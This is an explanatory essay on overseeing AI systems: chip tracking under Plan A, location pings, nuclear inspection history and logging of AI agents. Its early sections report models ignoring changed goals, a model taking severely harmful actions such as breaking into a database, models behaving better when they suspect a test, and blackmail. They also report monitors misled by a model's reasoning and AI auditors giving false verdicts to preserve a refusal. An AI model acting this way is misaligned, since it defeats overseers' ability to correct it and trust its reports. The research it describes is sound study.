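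Some models already keep pursuing an old goal after being given a new one. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 simulated quarters, then changed their instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The researchers can't tell whether the models that didn't switch failed to notice the change or ignored it. They also warn that models that resist goal drift may be harder to correct.

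Another of their simulations shows why drift isn't always bad. An AI in a hospital emergency department was instructed to put insured patients first, but it came under pressure from messages and deaths to treat the sickest first. The researchers counted any move towards the sickest patients as drift, so an AI would be rated most reliable if it kept putting insured patients first, even when an uninsured patient died as a result.

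A better design might have the overseer apply current law, so that parliament could change its targets by changing the law. But a dictator can change the law too. To tell a reform from a coup, the overseer would need its own criteria for which governments are legitimate, and its designers would have to choose those criteria in advance.

### What people can do to a machine

The best reason for optimism is that people can examine an AI in ways they could never examine an official. Historians still can't tell whether the NKVD's officers believed in the enemies they invented. Anthropic's researchers could repeatedly return Mythos 5 to the moment of its decision, change one fact and see what it did. They also used tools to look for signs of what was going on inside it. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tools picked up hints that it was representing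 them as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools sometimes produce false results.

AI can also do much of the testing. In its first public trial, Anthropic's auditing program, Petri, tested 14 models in 111 scenarios. No police force could put every recruit through that many staged temptations. The results can also help developers improve their models. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 per cent and 33 per cent.

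Those figures are hard to interpret, because the newer models did serious harm only when they said, correctly, that the situation was fake. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of that suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of blackmail in one experiment rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios and makes the tests more realistic, but that progress can be lost if models get better at spotting tests.

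AI testers have the same weaknesses as the systems they test. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI incident because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers hid the reasoning, it flagged about half. Lynch and colleagues also had AI auditors write up their investigations after the auditors learned that an honest verdict would train away a refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong verdict in all ten of its runs.

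All these methods also require access to the model and its records. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, read transcripts and question staff about the incidents for at least eight weeks. A security agency would have strong reasons to refuse to let outsiders inspect its overseer this way, since the records would show whom the overseer had been told to watch.

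## Would watching only chips and AI agents avoid these dangers?

If the danger comes from AI, a government could watch machines instead of people, and no one would have to wear a camera. It could watch computing power: the factories that make AI chips, the companies that buy them, the data centres that house them, and the training runs that use thousands of them to build a new model. It could also watch AI agents at work by recording which agent did what and for whom.

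Chips are convenient to monitor. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short advisory brief, describes computing power as one of the most promising targets for verification, partly because advanced AI requires it. Only a few factories can make the best chips, and the largest data centres are too big to hide. Counting chips also need not reveal much about anyone.

### The chip rules in Plan A

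The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. It is a story about how the United States and China could delay the arrival of superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Neither government trusts the other, so each needs a way to check that the other isn't secretly training dangerous AI.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists the main rules:

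- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy the chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
- Data centres register, accept inspections and protect themselves against cyberattacks.
- The chips eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time.
- Any data centre that trains AI publishes basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database. It must also be able to prove that it is running the code it claims to run.

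The two governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's estimate that they could trace 98.5 per cent of them, mostly by looking for giant data centres and checking sales records. They would move these chips to licensed sites, where each country's inspectors could install monitoring equipment in the other's buildings. The project calculates that a government hiding the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. A project member, commenting under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), put the chance of a secret project overtaking top human experts before 2040 at around 10 per cent, and the chance of the deal collapsing or badly weakening by then at about 50 per cent.

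### Is an AI chip like a box of Xanax?

Several critics called the plan Orwellian or a global panopticon. Alexander, who wrote some of it, replies that governments already regulate addictive medicines in much the same way. Factories that make Xanax and pharmacies that sell it register and accept inspections. Patients and doctors find the rules infuriating, but a month's supply costs only $14, and most people never notice the rules.

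He accepts that enforcing a law can do more harm than the law itself. The American ban on cocaine led to violent police raids and searches of people in the street. But he sees no reason why inspecting a few very large companies should have similar effects. He expects the chip industry, now about as heavily regulated as the average American industry, to join the most heavily regulated 5 per cent, and chip prices to rise by perhaps a few per cent.

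The comparison works well for the factories but less well for pharmacies, which record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can search. Oregon's law required a court order before police could see its prescription records, but the federal Drug Enforcement Administration demanded records without one, and an appeals court ruled in the agency's favour in 2017. So the part of drug regulation that keeps records on individuals has had the usual mission creep. Plan A's chip rules would avoid this only if their records covered companies and not individuals.

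Alexander also argues that the United States adopted comparable rules in January 2026 and hardly anyone objected. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) contains most of what he describes. A company exporting certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, must show that the buyer checks its own customers' identities and keeps the chips secure. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from the shipment. The exporter must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Iran and Russia.

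But these conditions apply only to exports to China and Macau, and the rule relaxed American policy, since officials had previously refused such exports by default. A company selling the same chips to a customer in Texas doesn't have to meet any of them. The rule is good evidence that the methods are practical, but we can learn little from it about how Americans would react to rules covering every data centre in their own country.

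### Phones, laptops and better algorithms

Under Plan A, people wouldn't need a licence for a home computer, at least at first. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000, so an ordinary laptop can't contain one. Someone could try to link many weaker machines together, but the largest training run spread over separate locations reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, and it used specialised AI chips. Nobody could secretly organise the 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers that the AI Futures Project estimates it would take to train one leading model.

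The project would act if production of consumer devices seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, which at present rates would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments could then cap the number of ordinary chips and let companies trade permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander says that at worst people would pay a tax. But hobbyists are afraid of exactly this kind of redesign, which would stop them from running certain calculations on their own computers.

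Counting devices also misses part of the problem, because a better training method has the same effect as more chips. Suppose the world has eight billion phones and computers, and training a dangerous model takes 5 per cent of them, or 400 million. If researchers halved the computing needed for the same model every year, about 390,000 devices would be enough after ten years. Linking that many devices would still be slow and awkward, but a large company or a criminal network might manage it.

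Plan A is meant to slow the discovery of better methods, and Alexander admits that this can't work forever. He writes that the deal becomes impossible to verify once people can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, and that preventing this altogether could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". He would rather complete the plan within a decade or two. The chip rules are therefore a narrow form of monitoring with a time limit, and a government that still felt threatened at the end would have strong reasons to widen them.

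Gaming chips may become a problem sooner. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that some can already do demanding AI work and that American export controls largely exempt them. If a regulator sets a performance limit, manufacturers have a reason to design chips just below it, and the regulator then has a reason to lower it.

Pressure to restrict hardware could extend to speech. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that restricting data centres would fail if researchers could still publish more efficient methods, and wanted to make sharing them a serious crime. A member of the project replied that restricting speech is generally bad and would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it given enough political support and a way to limit the damage.

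Plan A also extends monitoring beyond data centres. *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a mostly favourable review, quotes a passage in which governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, watch those zones much as they watch the data centres, and limit the number of robots. The reviewer thinks the project's alternative, an almost complete halt to AI research, would need "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", because nobody could draw a clear line between forbidden research and ordinary computer science.

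### From counting chips to reading conversations

A more serious objection is that watching chips could turn into watching everyone who uses them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, points out that Plan A would put nearly all AI computing in places where governments could physically read what passes through it. The plan predicts that most of the economy will depend on AI by then. If people ask an AI for advice about their businesses, marriages and election campaigns, a government with access to the data centres could read those conversations.

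Plan A would protect privacy through "zero data retention", under which companies don't store what consumers type. According to the essay, this guarantee is weak. The plan would reserve computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips for conversations that companies always delete, and 100 million for conversations that they delete only with some probability. It would allow up to 100 billion with no promise of deletion. At full capacity, about one-millionth of the total computing power would be reserved for conversations that are always deleted. Much of the rest would presumably run factories and laboratories, so these proportions exaggerate the loss of privacy, but these limits wouldn't stop a government from reading personal conversations too.

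People could normally escape this by using an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Plan A would stop companies from training new ones after 2030. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, but says nobody would search people's computers for old models, and that by 2030 leading models may be too expensive for companies to give away. The plan would instead make companies publish their research, so that rivals in several countries could build similar models. He worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the publishing requirement.

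One of the plan's authors replied to the essay that the plan would still work fairly well without the ban and with much more zero retention. The author also thinks surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies would have powerful AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. This is a reasonable answer for somebody choosing between plans. But if the plan's safety doesn't depend on reading private conversations, the governments could improve it by agreeing not to collect them.

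They might not keep such an agreement. Each government would have plenty of reason to catch the other hiding a data centre, but not much reason to protect the other's citizens, so mutual inspection protects the governments from each other without protecting the public from either. Another commenter asked why China would sign the version with zero retention if it could have the same deal without it.

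### How to find a smuggled chip

Governments are still a long way from Plan A, and in late 2026 most of the practical work aims to stop smugglers from taking American chips to China. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares ways of checking where a chip is. It favours a system of "pings", backed up by physical inspections.

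A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, which proves that the right chip has answered. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

*maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds*

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within three milliseconds is no more than 300 kilometres away, so it can't be in Beijing. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. But a slow reply might only mean that the network was busy. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also have a different machine in Singapore answer for the missing chip.

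Pings therefore give inspectors leads rather than proof of a crime. Feldgoise and colleagues think the system would be affordable and would help, but that people have given too little attention to its weaknesses. It intrudes little, since it reveals where a chip is but not what anyone is doing with it.

Other proposed features would reveal more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could report how much computing a training run used, what data went into it or how a company had deployed a model, while keeping trade secrets private. This would be a form of output-limited monitoring, with the same weakness that whoever chooses the questions can change them. The chip would also need to resist tampering by its owner, who can work on it in private and may have an advanced laboratory.

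Even good chip features would leave some dangerous AI unmonitored. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. An army that lets foreign inspectors into a data centre may still refuse to let them take apart a drone.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips haven't been diverted to unauthorized places. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department could choose between several methods, including pings and on-site audits, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which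 would give smugglers time to move chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft excludes consumer hardware and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. So it leaves out the remote halting that Plan A depends on.

An industry association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills that committee members want to add to the annual defence act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

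### The argument over back doors

A tracking system that American officials consider neutral may look like espionage to Chinese officials. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to spy on a device or control it. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' demands for chip tracking, but published no evidence that the H20 had back doors. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no back doors or kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers would eventually find them.

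That December, Nvidia described monitoring software that data-centre owners could choose to install. It has since made this kind of monitoring compulsory for some customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced stronger oversight of how people buy and use its products. AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool verifies the chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department.

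Nvidia may have no interest in what a Malaysian cloud company does with its chips, but the company still has to trust Nvidia and the American government. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. But the Commerce Department would certify that third party, which might not reassure China. Arms inspectors have faced this problem for decades.

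### How to count plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is probably the closest thing the world has to a neutral watcher. It checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't secretly using material from their reactors and laboratories to make them. Much of the work is bookkeeping. Each government declares how much nuclear material it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find:

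*missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

If a plant began the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 30 and sent away 20, it should have 110. If the inspectors find 109, they want to know what happened to the other kilogram. The agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

If a plant handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors could measure it only to within 1 per cent, they would be uncertain about 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Because measurement is imperfect, inspectors also seal containers, leave cameras in storage rooms and take dust samples. Plan A's missing 1.5 per cent of chips is a similar problem, though chips are easier to count than plutonium in liquid form is to measure.

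The agency's access has strict limits. Under the standard agreement, routine inspections take place at agreed points in sites the government has declared, and a government can reject individual inspectors. Many countries have also signed an additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, but the host can still cover sensitive equipment. If a government refuses access, the agency can't force its way in, but its board can report the government to the UN Security Council.

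These limits protect governments from spying, but they have also helped some of them hide cheating. Before 1991 Iraq did some of its secret weapons work at Tuwaitha, a complex where inspectors regularly checked its declared material but had no right to look in the other buildings. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors see two suspected waste sites and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

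The IAEA's staff are international civil servants who aren't allowed to take instructions from any government. They accept satellite pictures and other intelligence from governments, but they aren't supposed to give inspection secrets in return. Iran has repeatedly accused the agency of helping its enemies. Even so, most countries with nuclear power have let the inspectors in for decades.

### The inspectors in Iraq

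After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM could go almost anywhere, and it destroyed many weapons, but Iraq persistently lied to it. The inspectors therefore began to study how Iraq was hiding things, and by the mid-1990s they were intercepting Iraqi radio messages.

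The organisations that were hiding weapons documents also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who learned how they moved files between buildings would also learn something about how they moved him. This information was of great interest to the United States, which wanted to get rid of him. The United States also lent a lot of staff and equipment to UNSCOM, which relied on governments for both.

In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it to listen to the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM. By then the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq, and some analysts thought that information from the inspections had helped choose the targets. UN weapons inspectors didn't return for almost four years.

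This didn't require UNSCOM's inspectors to be spies. Many of them seem to have wanted only to find weapons, and the commission apparently didn't know about the hidden equipment. The government that supplied the machines had another use for them. An AI overseer could be in the same position, honestly checking data centres through cameras and cables that somebody else had installed.

Several differences help explain why the IAEA has kept more trust than UNSCOM. Its staff aren't on loan from governments that pay their salaries. It asks mostly about quantities of material, whereas UNSCOM ended up asking how a hostile government's security services worked. It also works mainly with governments that have agreed to inspections, while Iraq had just lost a war. With only two cases, nobody can say which difference mattered most. But the UN seems to have thought staffing and intelligence were important.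 It put the inspectors of UNSCOM's successor on its own payroll, and their head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give them intelligence but would get none back.

For chips, this suggests an international staff, equipment that every party has examined, and questions about amounts rather than content. It also suggests that the arrangement will be under the most strain when somebody cheats. Inspectors who suspect a hidden data centre will want to know who visits it, what they say on the phone and where its electricity goes, and other people will want that information too.

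### Name tags and diaries for AI agents

Chip rules can't reveal what an AI agent does after a company has legally trained it. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues consider three ways to find out. An *agent identifier* might tell an airline, for instance, that it is dealing with an AI, which company made the AI and whom to contact if something goes wrong. An *activity log* records what the agent received, what it produced and which tools it used. In *real-time monitoring*, software checks the agent's actions as they happen and can stop one, such as a large payment to an unknown account.

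A later paper by Chan and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), adds ways to link an agent to a legally responsible person or company, report incidents and undo an agent's actions. These would be useful. For example, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke into a security company's database during a test, the company could have used an identifier to find out whom to call. An agent that has gone wrong might not show its identifier, but websites could refuse to deal with agents that don't show one.

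An airline needs to know only that a responsible person stands behind the agent, so an identifier needn't include the user's name. A log is different, because an agent does whatever its user asks. Suppose a teacher called Anna has an assistant that handles her messages, shopping and appointments. This might be part of its log for one Tuesday:

| Time | What the agent did | What the log suggests about Anna |
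|---|---|---|
| 07.15 | Ordered more of an antidepressant | She is being treated for depression |
| 08.40 | Moved a meeting to fit in a fertility clinic | She is trying to have a child |
| 12.30 | Summarised three guides to starting a trade union | She may be organising her colleagues |
| 15.10 | Drafted an angry email to the head teacher, then deleted it | What she thought and decided not to say |
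| 18.05 | Compared the fees of divorce lawyers | Her marriage is in trouble, and her husband may not know |
| 21.50 | Booked a coach to a protest in the capital | Her politics, and where she will be on Saturday |

The agent did nothing wrong, and everything worth knowing in its log is about Anna. The log reveals more than a phone tap would, because it includes an email she never sent. Her privacy would be at risk even if the agent never reported anyone on its own initiative, since someone else could search the log later.

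Even with the text removed, a list of the services the agent contacted would still include the clinic, the lawyers and the coach company. Removing her name wouldn't make her anonymous. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million mobile phone users, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

The privacy problem is smaller for agents that don't work for a particular person. The log of an agent that repairs software in a data centre mostly shows which files it changed. An AI company could record everything such agents do, and would have good reason to, because an agent with access to the company's code could do a lot of damage. For personal agents, a safer design would keep the full log on the user's device and delete it after a few weeks. The only thing a monitor could send out would be a warning that the agent had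 tried something on a short, fixed list, such as breaking into a computer. A court could order the user to hand over the log.

Some people will run agents on their own computers, where no company keeps a log. Chan and colleagues suggest that providers of computing power and online services could help make these agents visible, but warn that this could threaten privacy and concentrate power. A government that insisted on seeing every agent would eventually want access to every home computer. Enforcing the chip rules would require the same access if training became cheap enough.

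### What a narrower target changes

Errors are much easier to handle when monitoring covers data centres instead of people. If inspectors monitored 2,000 large data centres and wrongly suspected 1 per cent of them, they would make 20 unnecessary visits. The companies could afford lawyers, and nobody would be sent to a detention camp. The same error rate applied to a billion people would produce ten million false suspects.

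| Harm | Counting and locating chips | Logging personal AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Persecution of opponents | Difficult, because the records are mostly about companies | Easy for a government that can search the logs |
| Private misuse | Little to find except trade secrets | Staff could look up a former partner |
| Error | An unnecessary inspection or a delayed shipment | An accusation against a person |
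| Mission creep | Towards home computers, and from amounts of computing to its content | Towards any offence that leaves a trace in a log |
| Chilling effects | Slight, except among people who build AI | Likely, because people tell their assistants so much |
| Entrenched power | Serious if somebody can switch the chips off | Serious, because the logs reveal what opponents are planning |

Chip monitoring generally avoids these dangers, but remote halting is an exception because it adds a power that plutonium inspectors have never had. In an economy that runs on AI, whoever could halt the chips could cripple a rival country, and a government could use the same power at home to shut down a newspaper or an opposition party. Requiring the United States and China to agree before either could halt anything would make abuse less likely. But a country caught cheating would refuse to agree, so Plan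 A lets either country halt chips without the other's consent.
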